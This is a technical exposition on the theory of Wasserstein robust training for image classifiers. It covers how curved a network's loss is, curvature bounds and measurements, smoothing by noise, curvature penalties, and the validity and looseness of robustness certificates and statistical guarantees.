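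The ratio of $G$ to $L$ limits how far the adversary can move an image. For the guarantee to cover a move of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, $G/L$ must be above 0.5, so the curvature constant $L$ must be less than twice the steepest slope $G$. The perturbation that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon, 0.007 on every coordinate, has a Euclidean length of about 2.7. To cover it, $L$ would have to be below $0.37\,G$. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a typical image moves much less than the limit. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues infer that real networks are far too curved, because even their slopes are hard to bound and the upper bounds in the literature are very large. An upper bound can be far above the true value, so their inference needs support from measurements of the curvature itself.

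## How curved the loss of a neural network is

Whether the guarantee covers useful perturbations depends on how a network's curvature constant $L$ compares with its steepest slope $G$. Computing $L$ exactly is impractical for deep networks. The weights give an upper bound, and measuring the curvature at particular images gives a lower bound, but the two bounds can be very far apart.

### Bounds built up layer by layer

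Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the curvature of a network by treating it as one function inside another. Let $g$ be the lower layers and $f$ the upper ones, so that the network computes $h(x)=f(g(x))$. By the chain rule, the matrix of first derivatives is $Dh(x)=Df(g(x))\,Dg(x)$. Moving $x$ changes both factors, and in the Euclidean norm this gives

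$$L_{Dh}\;\le\;L_f\,L_{Dg}+L_{Df}\,L_g^2 .$$

$L_f$ and $L_g$ are the steepest slopes of the two parts, and $L_{Df}$ and $L_{Dg}$ limit how fast their derivatives change. The first term is the curvature of the lower layers multiplied by the upper layers' slope. The second is the curvature of the upper layers multiplied by the square of the lower layers' slope. The slope is squared because $g$ scales any movement of the input before it reaches $f$, and the chain rule then multiplies the resulting change in $Df$ by the slope of $g$ again.

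Applying the inequality one layer at a time gives a bound for the whole network. If every layer has a slope of at most 2 and a curvature of at most 1, the curvature bound is 6 for two layers, 496 for five and 523,776 for ten, while the slope bound for ten layers is 1,024. If every slope is at most 1 instead, the curvature bound for ten layers is 10. Depth is therefore a problem mainly when the layers amplify their inputs. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives a similar bound as a sum over layers of each layer's curvature times a product of slopes.

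The loss function acts as a final layer. As a function of the network's outputs, cross-entropy has a slope of at most $\sqrt2$ and a curvature of at most 1/2. The bound on $L$ therefore includes half the square of the network's slope bound. If the slope bound is too large by some factor, that term is too large by the square of the factor.

### How loose the bounds are

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing even the steepest slope of a ReLU network is NP-hard with only two layers. Each ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so the slope of the network depends on which units are on, and the number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

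The usual upper bound multiplies the largest amplification factors of all the layers. It is exact only if each layer amplifies most the same direction as the layer before it, which rarely happens. Scaman and Virmaux tightened the bound by considering neighbouring layers together. In an idealised case where the directions are unrelated, this reduces the bound by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five linear layers.

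They tried both bounds on convolutional networks for MNIST and compared them with the steepest slope that a random search (simulated annealing) could find.

| Layers | Product of layer bounds | Tightened bound | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

The true slope lies between the values in the last two columns, which differ by a factor of about 7,600 for ten layers. Scaman and Virmaux suspect that the search results are too low, but they also trained small networks with only two inputs, where a fine grid gives nearly the true value. For ten layers, the grid gave 17.1, the tightened bound 2,463 and the plain product 19,248. So at least in this case, most of the gap came from the upper bounds being too high.

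For a smooth network with the same slope bound as the ten-layer MNIST network, the half-square term alone would make the bound on $L$ about $3.4\times10^{11}$. Using the steepest slope found by the search instead of the slope bound, the term would be about 5,800. A penalty based on the larger number would keep every perturbation shorter than four millionths, which is too short to be useful, although the true curvature might permit much longer ones.

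For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a slope bound of $3.62\times10^7$ and tightened it to $5.45\times10^6$. They thought the first bound was probably well above the true value, but left open how far off such bounds are. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues support their criticism by citing a bound on the order of $10^6$, and add that bounding the curvature is often even harder. Their point is a good argument that one cannot *prove* $\gamma>L/2$ for a large network at a useful $\gamma$, but much weaker evidence that the condition is false, because the bounds far exceeded the true slopes in the small networks.

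### What measurements show

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the curvature of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian at 100 random test images, using differences between gradients:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hv)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

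Only a few eigenvalues were large, so the loss was strongly curved in a few directions and nearly linear in the others. But an adversary tends to move in the curved directions. On CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the networks for a few more epochs on adversarial examples, and the eigenvalues fell sharply. Attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 also suggest that the loss became much closer to linear at this scale. If the loss were linear near the images, one attack step would lower accuracy about as much as 20. The original network kept 38.0% accuracy against the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% against one step and 56.9% against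 20.

$L$ may therefore be far smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one, and WRM is a form of adversarial training. This doesn't settle the dispute about the guaranteed range, because adversarial training usually flattens the slopes too, and the longest guaranteed move depends on the ratio $G/L$, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues didn't measure. Their eigenvalues also come from a small number of images, whereas $L$ is the largest curvature anywhere.

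Comparing curvature figures from different papers also requires checking the pixel scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255. An eigenvalue of 1 on that scale becomes 65,025 on a scale from 0 to 1, because curvature changes with the square of the unit.

### Three checks of concavity

We can check for too much upward curvature everywhere, at the training points, or along the path that gradient ascent takes. The results can differ, as they do for the logistic classifier from the previous section, with a weight of 4 and $L=4$. For the data point at 1, ascent misses the true maximum when $\gamma=0.9$.

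Of these checks, only a global bound on $L$ proves the condition for every possible input, including test images. In the logistic example, it requires $\gamma>2$, which correctly rules out $\gamma=0.9$. For a deep network, it may rule out every penalty that would be useful in practice.

Sinha and colleagues probably used the Hessian check at the training points to get their figure of 98% concavity on MNIST. A single eigenvalue above $2\gamma$ proves that the objective is not concave, but passing the check does not prove that it is concave. In the example, the second derivative at the data point is 0.28, so the check passes for any $\gamma$ above 0.14, although ascent already fails at $\gamma = 0.9$.

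For ReLU networks, the result can be even more misleading. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the outputs of such a network are piecewise linear, so their Hessian at a point is zero, however sharp the nearby kinks are. They therefore measured gradient differences over a finite distance. The single-ReLU loss discussed earlier would pass the Hessian check at every positive $\gamma$, even for data points where ascent misses the best perturbation.

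Checking the curvature along the ascent path can reveal high curvature just beyond the data point and can confirm that ascent stopped at a local maximum, but it can't show that this is the global maximum. In the logistic example, ascent moves only from 1 to 0.952, and the second derivative along that path stays below 0.35, well under the permitted 1.8. The global maximum is at $-1.204$, beyond a region that ascent never enters, where the second derivative reaches 4.

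Even without a global bound on $L$, one can prove that ascent finds the maximum. With step size $1/(2\gamma)$, ascent stays within the ball of radius $G/(2\gamma)$ around the data point, which also contains every maximum. If all Hessian eigenvalues inside this ball are strictly between $-2\gamma$ and $2\gamma$, there is only one maximum and ascent finds it. For a logistic data point at 2, this check succeeds at $\gamma=1.25$, although the global condition requires $\gamma>2$. For the data point at 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the ball includes the curved region around the decision boundary, so the check correctly fails.

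It is hard to prove anything about a ball in 3,072 dimensions, since sampling points from it isn't enough. Entesari and colleagues' "anchored" constants may help. These compare the gradient at one fixed point with the gradient everywhere else, instead of comparing all pairs of points, so they can be smaller. For $\tanh$, for example, the anchored slope constant at 2 is below 0.582, while the ordinary one is 1. If $A$ is the anchored curvature constant at the data point, $g$ is the length of the gradient there and $\gamma>A/2$, every maximum lies within $g/(2\gamma-A)$ of that point. This can be a much smaller ball, but one still has to show that it contains only one maximum.

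These checks each apply to one set of weights, but the convergence theorem requires the condition to hold throughout training. A $\gamma$ that is too small at the start may be large enough later if adversarial training lowers the curvature, as it did in ResNet-18.

### Smoothing the loss with noise

Instead of raising $\gamma$, one can lower $L$. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, add Gaussian noise to the input and use the average loss,

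$$\hat\ell(\theta;x)=\mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta;x+\sigma u)\big],$$

where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging rounds off the kinks, so this works for ReLU networks too. If the original loss always lies between 0 and $M$, the smoothed loss has a curvature constant of at most $2M/\sigma^2$.

The derivation starts from the Hessian of the smoothed loss,

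$$\nabla^2\hat\ell(\theta;x)=\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta;x+\sigma u)\,(uu^\top-I)\big].$$

Yang and colleagues bound the contributions of $uu^\top$ and $I$ separately, by $M/\sigma^2$ each. Their argument for $uu^\top$ mistakenly takes the average squared length of $u$ to be 1, when it is the number of dimensions $d$. The result is still correct. The component of $u$ in any single direction is a standard normal number $s$, and the curvature in that direction is $\mathbb E[\ell\,(s^2-1)]/\sigma^2$. Since $s^2$ averages 1, the $s^2$ and $1$ terms each contribute at most $M/\sigma^2$.

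This argument also gives a sharper bound of about $0.48M/\sigma^2$, because the expectation is largest when the loss is $M$ wherever $s^2>1$ and zero elsewhere. Similarly, the slope of the smoothed loss is at most about $0.40M/\sigma$.

For squared Euclidean distance, the noise adds only a constant, $d\sigma^2$, to the transport cost, so the condition is still $\gamma>L/2$. A penalty chosen to meet this condition using the sharper bound limits every move to less than $0.40/0.48$ times $\sigma$, or about $0.82\sigma$, whatever $M$ is. Covering a perturbation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, would therefore take noise with a standard deviation above 0.6. A particular network may be less curved than the bound allows, which would permit smaller penalties and longer moves, but one would have to show this separately.

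Yang and colleagues did not meet the proven condition in their experiments. They mostly used $\sigma=0.1$ and penalties $\gamma$ between 0.25 and 5. Even at $\gamma=5$, the sharper bound requires a loss that never exceeds 0.21. They trained with cross-entropy, which has no upper limit and is 2.3 for a uniform guess among ten classes.

Their certificate doesn't need concavity to be valid, provided that one can find the true maximum. It bounds the worst average loss over all distributions of *noisy* perturbed images within a radius $\rho$ by $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of a modified surrogate:

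$$\phi^\sigma_\gamma(\theta;x_0)=\sup_x\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta;x+\sigma u)-\gamma\|x+\sigma u-x_0\|^2\big].$$

Yang and colleagues show that this bound is never higher than the one from the original surrogate for the same network, because an average over noisy inputs cannot exceed the highest value over all inputs. But the noise also restricts the adversary, so a lower certificate doesn't by itself mean that the network is more robust.

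The noise also adds to the transport cost. On CIFAR-10, $d\sigma^2$ is 30.7 at $\sigma=0.1$, which corresponds to a distance of about 5.5 before any adversarial perturbation. Yang and colleagues report radii between 0.28 and 1.53 for this data set, so their radii presumably exclude the noise.

### How smoothing compares with WRM, and its cost in accuracy

Yang and colleagues' training method, noisy adversarial learning (NAL), usually takes four ascent steps per image, each averaged over four noise samples, and also adds noise at test time. They compared it with WRM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, using ELUs for both. Under 20-step PGD attacks, NAL was more accurate than WRM at every $\gamma$ they tried.

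NAL networks with ReLUs did better still. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and $\gamma=1.5$, accuracy against Euclidean perturbations of size 1 was 64.7% with ReLUs and 54.7% with ELUs, while accuracy on clean images was about the same. The smooth activations that WRM's theory requires may therefore reduce robustness, a drawback that smoothing by noise avoids.

I would not put much weight on the absolute numbers, because some of them look too good. One NAL network kept 76.2% accuracy at size 1.53 on CIFAR-10, only four points below its accuracy on clean images. The leading classifiers that Bai and colleagues tested with AutoAttack averaged 75.8% at size 0.5. Gradient attacks on a classifier with random noise can be too weak, because the gradients are noisy too. Yang and colleagues tried 100 PGD steps instead of 20 in another setting and got almost the same accuracy, but extra steps don't necessarily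 solve this problem.

More noise brings the guarantee closer but makes the network less accurate. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at $\gamma=1.16$, along with the longest move the sharper bound can guarantee at each noise level.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy at attack size 1 | Longest guaranteed move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 84.6% | 66.9% | 0.10 |
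| 0.25 | 81.2% | 58.8% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 51.4% | 0.41 |

The last column assumes a bounded loss and a penalty just above the threshold, and these runs had neither. Still, clean accuracy was almost 13 points lower at the highest noise level than at the lowest, and accuracy under attack also fell. Even the highest noise level would not guarantee robustness to a move of 0.5.

### Penalising curvature

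Another remedy is to train the network to be less curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed curvature regularisation (CURE), which adds the following penalty to the loss:

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x+hv)-\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x)\|^2.$$

The direction $v$ follows the signs of the gradient, since the curvature tends to be high in that direction. The penalty takes two gradient computations, while a strong adversary takes around ten. It was applied for 20 epochs to networks that had already undergone ordinary training. These networks were then attacked with 20 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255. WideResNet is a larger network of the same family as ResNet-18.

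| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | CURE | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, under attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE never trains on adversarial examples, so its results are good evidence that low curvature itself makes networks more robust. Accuracy on clean images fell by 13.7 points for ResNet-18 and 11.5 for WideResNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, and the WideResNet kept 41.1% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% against an attack that doesn't use gradients. But CURE's penalty only reduces curvature in one direction near each training image, so it doesn't bound $L$.

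Later work tried to control curvature more directly. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) argues that CURE actually penalises differences between gradients. It penalises the Hessian's operator norm (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) instead. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) studies the activation function. In a two-layer network, the input Hessian depends directly on the activation's second derivative, and in measurements, activations with higher curvature also produced larger top eigenvalues. The second derivative of an ELU gets as high as 1, whereas that of softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, never exceeds 0.25. Replacing ELUs with softplus would therefore be an easy way to tighten the layer-by-layer bound.

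Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, instead derived a global bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues that one can compute efficiently and minimise during training. Their bound applies to networks with a single output. Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to several outputs and other norms, and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A curvature bound of this kind gives a guarantee for each image separately. Suppose the correct class leads another class by a margin $m$, the gradient of that margin has length $g$, and its curvature constant is at most $K$. Then no Euclidean perturbation shorter than

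$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2+2Km}-g}{K}$$

can make the other class win. For $m=g=1$, this radius is 0.5 at $K=4$ and 0.13 at $K=100$, and it approaches 1 as $K$ goes to zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found the same formula in 2018, but with the curvature measured at the image in place of $K$, which makes it an approximation and not a proof.

These certificates don't simulate an adversary, so their validity doesn't depend on gradient ascent finding the right maximum. But they do need a bound on the curvature, and they inherit that bound's looseness.

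## What the robustness certificate guarantees

The curvature-based certificates in the previous section cover one image at a time. WRM has a certificate for the whole population, which one computes from the perturbed training images. Sinha and colleagues prove it as Theorem 3. Suppose that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$ and that the $n$ training examples are independent draws from a distribution $P_0$. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ (95% for $t=3$),

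$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon_n(t)$$

for all parameters $\theta$, all radii $\rho$ and all penalties $\gamma$ at once. The left side is the worst expected loss over all distributions near the population. The right side needs only the training data and a statistical term, $\epsilon_n(t)$.

The proof starts from weak duality, the half of the duality theorem that gives an upper bound for any reference distribution. Applied to $P_0$, it bounds the worst-case expected loss by $\gamma\rho$ plus the population average of the surrogate. This step involves no approximation and holds for every $\rho$, so one training run gives a bound at every radius.

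The proof then replaces the population average with the training average. If the parameters were fixed in advance, the two would usually differ by at most about $M/\sqrt n$, because the training average would be a mean of $n$ independent bounded numbers. But training chooses parameters that make the surrogate low on these particular examples, so the training average tends to be too low. The proof therefore bounds the error for all parameters at once, which can make $\epsilon_n(t)$ very large.

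### A straight line above the worst case

Without the statistical term, the certificate for a given model and $\gamma$ is a straight line in $\rho$ that starts at the average surrogate and rises with slope $\gamma$. The worst-case loss over a ball around the training data is a concave function of $\rho$, because at a radius halfway between two others, an adversary can mix the worst-case distributions for those two in equal parts. The line touches this curve at the achieved radius, where the equality from the section on penalties holds. A concave curve lies below its tangent, so the certificate is valid at every radius but becomes looser away from the achieved one.

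The table shows this for the logistic classifier used earlier, with a weight of 4, a single data point at distance 1 from the boundary, and $\gamma=2$. The achieved radius is about 0.0004.

| Radius $\rho$ | Certificate | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0188 | 0.0181 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 0.01 | 0.0388 | 0.0297 |
| 0.25 | 0.519 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 18.0 | 8.0 |

Since $\rho$ is a squared distance, the certificate grows with the square of the distance the adversary may move the data. The slope of the loss is bounded here, so the true worst-case loss grows at most linearly with that distance. The certificate therefore becomes too loose to be useful at large radii, whatever the model.

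A smaller $\gamma$ gives a flatter line that starts higher. By the duality theorem, the lowest of all these lines at a given radius equals the worst-case loss there. One can therefore choose $\gamma$ to suit the radius of interest and recompute the certificate without retraining the network. In the example, the line for $\gamma=1$ is exact for every radius from 0.0018 to 3.83. But gradient ascent is only guaranteed to find the surrogate when $\gamma>L/2$, so the flattest line that one can trust without further checks has a slope just above $L/2$. For a highly curved network, this line is steep, so the certificate is informative only at very small radii.

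### The price of covering all parameters

The size of $\epsilon_n(t)$ depends on covering numbers. Each choice of $\theta$ gives one loss function. The covering number at precision $\epsilon$ is the smallest number of functions such that every one of these loss functions is within $\epsilon$ of some function in the collection, at every input. The main part of $\epsilon_n(t)$ contains the square root of the logarithm of this number, averaged over different precisions, and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. (The printed theorem also multiplies this part by $\gamma$, but the corollary that follows lacks the factor and the argument doesn't need it.)

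Once $\gamma$ is fixed, the adversary does not add to this complexity. If two loss functions differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every input, subtracting the same penalty from both does not change the difference, so their highest values also differ by at most $\epsilon$. A collection that covers the losses therefore gives one of the same size that covers the surrogates. Sinha and colleagues use this to obtain the same kind of guarantee as for ordinary training, although the adversary chooses among infinitely many distributions. However, the argument requires the losses to be close at every input the adversary can reach. Bounds for ordinary training can use less demanding measures of closeness, because they depend on the loss only where the data are.

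For a model with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ examples, Corollary 1 gives a statistical term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the parameters stay in a bounded set and the loss changes at a limited rate as they change. With a million parameters and MNIST's 60,000 training images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4.1, before multiplying by constants that depend on the size of the loss. A uniform guess among ten digits has a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so a certificate with this term would be uninformative. Reducing $\sqrt{d/n}$ to 0.1 would take 100 million images.

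Sinha and colleagues concede that covering numbers can be "prohibitively large for deep networks" and that the bounds may be too large for security-critical applications. They leave out $\epsilon_n(t)$ when they plot the certificate. They point out that most learning-theoretic guarantees for deep learning have the same problem, and suggest replacing the covering numbers with finer measures, such as margin-based bounds. Theorem 3 is good evidence that the method will work with enough data, but it doesn't provide a usable number for a deep network.

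### Certificates from test data

One can avoid the statistical term by asking only about a specific set of test examples. The chain of risks from the section on penalties holds for them too. If there are $m$ of them and $\hat P_{\text{test}}$ is their distribution, then for all $\gamma$ and $\rho$ their worst-case average loss is at most

$$ \gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{\hat P_{\text{test}}}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)],$$

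whether the adversary has a shared budget of $\rho$ or a separate limit of $\rho$ on each example. This bound involves no probability and no covering number, and it holds for a network of any size.

The bound concerns only these $m$ examples, but a statement about the population is now within reach. The test examples had no influence on the parameters, so the bound no longer has to hold for all parameters at once. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and one fixes $\gamma$ beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded numbers, gives

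$$\mathbb E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\le\mathbb E_{\hat P_{\text{test}}}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the 10,000 test images of MNIST and $\delta=0.05$, the added term is $0.012M$. Trying 100 values of $\gamma$ and keeping the best raises it only to $0.019M$. The covering-number problem is therefore serious if one insists on certifying a network from its own training data, but anyone with a decent test set can get around it.

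### Whether the achieved radius carries over

The achieved radius $\hat\rho_n(\theta)$ measures how far the adversary moves the training examples on average. It would be a misleading measure of robustness if the adversary moved new images much farther or much less. Theorem 4 shows that if the inputs are bounded and either the cost or the loss changes at a limited rate, the average movement on the training data is close to the average movement on the population, for all parameter values at once. For a model with $d$ parameters, the difference is again of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

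This theorem relies on $\gamma>L/2$. By Lemma 1, nearby parameter vectors then have similar perturbed images and so similar achieved radii, which lets a finite collection represent them all. The margin $2\gamma-L$ enters the bound only through a logarithm, so a $\gamma$ close to the threshold does less harm here than in the optimisation. Below the threshold, the argument fails because two distant perturbed images can be equally good for the adversary, and a tiny change in the weights can make it switch from one to the other.

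The certificate doesn't depend on Theorem 4, because Theorem 3 holds at any radius and $\hat\rho_n(\theta)$ is just one radius we can use in it. For a finished network, it is simpler to measure the average movement on test images.

### From loss to classification errors

Users of a classifier usually care about how often it is wrong, whereas the certificate bounds the average loss. With cross-entropy, one can convert between them. If a classifier gets an example wrong, some other label has a score at least as high as the correct one. The correct label's probability is then at most 1/2, and the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. Errors with a total probability of $q$ therefore contribute at least $0.693q$ to the average loss. So the worst-case error rate satisfies

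$$\text{error rate within }\rho\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]}{\log 2},$$

where the expectation is over the data that one wants to certify.

In the logistic example, the certificate at $\rho=0.01$ is 0.0388, so this bound is 5.6%. The true worst-case error rate is 1%, because the adversary has to move probability a distance of 1 to reach the boundary and can move only a hundredth of it that far. At $\rho=0.25$, the bound is 75% and the true worst-case rate is 25%. The bound reaches 100% when the certificate reaches 0.693.

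Capping each surrogate at $\log 2$ before averaging tightens the bound and keeps it valid. A badly misclassified image then counts as one error instead of several. Capping also removes the need to assume a bounded loss, which is hard to justify for cross-entropy because the correct label's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. With 10,000 test images, the Hoeffding term becomes 1.2 percentage points of error and contains no unknown constant.

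A low certificate guarantees few errors, but a classifier with a high certificate may also make few. Suppose a ten-class problem has a region of images that all belong to one class. Classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 11% everywhere in the region and splits the rest evenly among the other nine labels, so it is always right, with a loss of 2.21. Classifier B gives the correct label 49% and one wrong label 51%, so it is always wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. If the adversary cannot leave the region, these are also the worst-case losses, and training to minimise them would select B over A.

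The 2026 version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, by Le, Dao and colleagues, proves that such reversals are possible at every positive radius. For cross-entropy and several other common losses, there is always a data set on which a classifier that is wrong almost all the time has a lower worst-case loss than one that makes no errors under the strongest allowed attack. The paper also shows that the only losses that guarantee the same ranking by worst-case loss as by worst-case error, for every data set, radius and pair of classifiers, are positive multiples of the zero-one loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) plus a constant for each label. None of these losses is smooth, so WRM's theory does not cover them.

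These results allow arbitrary classifiers and data, so we can't infer from them how often the two rankings disagree in practice. Le and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with eight other networks on CIFAR-10 and found that one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack than the ResNet-18. They also selected individual images to show that the network with the lower worst-case cross-entropy can be wrong where the other is right. Both comparisons rely on attacks, which give only lower bounds on the worst-case loss and error, so the true worst-case rankings could differ.

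For the same reason, a certificate and an attack are complementary, since the true error rate lies between the values they give. A stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Le and colleagues designed their attack to cause errors under a budget shared across images. It moves each image towards several rival classes until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halves the last step to find a point just across the boundary. It stops there because moving the image deeper into the wrong class would raise the cross-entropy but use budget without causing another error. A linear programme then determines how much probability to move from each image to the points found for it.

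A ResNet-18 classified 84.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255 in every image, reduced its accuracy to 55.5%. Under a budget shared across images, which limited the root mean square of the images' largest pixel changes to 8/255, the gradient attack of Bai and colleagues reduced accuracy to 46.7%, and the new attack reduced it to 25.2%. The earlier comparison of shared and separate budgets therefore probably understated the difference between them.

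### What it means for a particular image

Because the perturbation budget is averaged over the images, a certified loss of 0.05 at some radius still allows up to 7% of them to have adversarial examples very close to them.

However, applied to a single image, the test-data bound does give a promise about that image. Sinha and colleagues suggest using it with assigned labels to examine how sensitive the model is at a particular sample. Let $\hat y$ be the label that the network predicts for $x$. If

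$$\gamma\rho+\phi_\gamma\big(\theta;(x,\hat y)\big)<\log 2,$$

then every point within a distance $\sqrt\rho$ of $x$ has a loss below $\log 2$ for the label $\hat y$, so the prediction cannot change. The certified distance is $\sqrt{(\log 2-\phi_\gamma)/\gamma}$.

In the logistic example with $\gamma=2$, the certified radius is 0.58, while the decision boundary is at distance 1. The adversary that computes the surrogate moves the point only 0.019. The certificate can therefore cover perturbations much larger than those used in training, which partly answers the criticism that the training perturbations are too small. However, the bound is loose, and it does not by itself make training against small perturbations effective.

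High curvature again limits what one can certify. With pixel values from 0 to 1, certifying a distance of 0.5 requires $\gamma$ below $\log 2/0.25$, or about 2.8, even for an image with almost no loss. If the proof that ascent finds the maximum relies on $\gamma>L/2$, then $L$ must be below about 5.5. The provable upper bounds on $L$ for deep networks are usually far higher.

### When the search misses the maximum

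Theorem 3 is valid for every $\gamma$, including those below $L/2$, because it uses the true surrogate. Gradient ascent only finds the value at the point where it stops. This value can't exceed the true maximum and may be well below it. The average of these values is therefore a lower bound on the average surrogate, so adding $\gamma\rho$ to it doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

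In the logistic example, ascent at $\gamma=0.5$ returns a surrogate of 0.022. At $\rho=1$, the computed certificate would be 0.52, which is below the true worst-case loss of 1.02. Trying many penalties and keeping the lowest certificate is especially likely to produce a false one, because the computed value is too low whenever ascent misses a maximum. The test-data version has the same problem, and a larger test set doesn't help, because the error is in each surrogate and not in the sampling.

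Above the threshold, even an ascent that stops early can give a valid bound. Let $v$ be the penalised loss where ascent stops and $h$ the length of its gradient there. Since the objective curves downward by at least $2\gamma-L$ everywhere, its maximum satisfies

$$\phi_\gamma\le v+\frac{h^2}{2(2\gamma-L)}.$$

Replacing the surrogate with the right-hand side makes the certificate rigorous, apart from rounding errors. But this requires a proven upper bound on $L$, and an estimate from a few Hessians is not enough.

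The capped error bound still works when only some images can be verified, as long as the user counts every unverified image as an error. Sinha and colleagues report strong concavity for 98% of the MNIST training data, but their figure is not a proof. If one could prove strong concavity for 98% of the test images, the other 2% would add at most 2 percentage points to the bound. With the usual 15 steps and no bound on $L$, the certificate is only an estimate of the worst case.

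### Newer statistical guarantees

Much of the statistical theory of DRO deals with a radius that shrinks as data accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the observed distribution converges to the true one while the radius goes to zero, the robust problem turns into the ordinary one. A shrinking radius is sensible when it is meant to prevent overfitting. But an attacker doesn't get weaker as the defender collects more data, so adversarial training needs guarantees for a fixed radius.

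Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, provide such guarantees. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, and training comes within $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the lowest worst-case training loss, except with probability $\delta_{\text{opt}}$. Then the worst-case population loss of the trained model exceeds the best achievable one by less than

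$$4D_n+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\epsilon,$$

except with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon^2n/(2\beta^2)}+\delta_{\text{opt}}$. $D_n$ measures the complexity of the model and again comes from covering numbers. The exponential term is harmless. For $\beta=1$, 60,000 examples and $\epsilon=0.02$, it is about six in a million.

None of these terms depends on the radius. Birrell and Shen point out that an earlier bound for a fixed radius contains a factor that goes to infinity as the radius shrinks to zero (for any Wasserstein order above 1), and that other earlier bounds don't go to zero however much data one has. A defence against imperceptible changes needs a bound that remains useful at small radii. Theorem 3 also has no factor that grows as the radius shrinks, but it bounds the loss of a given model and doesn't compare it with that of the best possible model.

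The new proof also fills a gap in the old one. Theorem 3 is stated for all $\gamma$ simultaneously, but its proof in the appendix of the 2018 paper handles one $\gamma$ at a time. That is enough if $\gamma$ is fixed before training, but not if the user chooses it afterwards to get the best certificate. Birrell and Shen cover the whole range with a finite grid. For squared Euclidean cost, the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by at most $G^2/(4\gamma)$, so all sufficiently large $\gamma$ give nearly the same surrogate. For smaller $\gamma$, a small change in $\gamma$ changes the surrogate by at most the size of that change times the largest possible transport cost.

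The grid makes little difference to the bound. With $G=1$, a precision of 0.1 and a maximum squared distance of 784 between two MNIST images, the grid multiplies the covering number by about 9,800, which adds 9.2 to its logarithm. For a network with a million parameters, the usual bound on that logarithm is in the millions. Birrell and Shen also conclude that moving from ordinary to robust training weakens the statistical bounds only modestly in most of their examples.

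Their results also cover more kinds of adversary. The transport cost can be zero within a fixed distance of each image and rise beyond it, as in the relaxed per-image limits that Bui and colleagues train with. PGD's strict limit is a special case. Another set of results allows the adversary to reweight the examples as well as move them, which makes training concentrate on the hardest ones. These results apply only to classification and need enough examples of every class. If a class makes up 0.1% of the population and there are 60,000 training examples, the term for that class alone allows a failure probability of about 89%, so the guarantee is practically useless.

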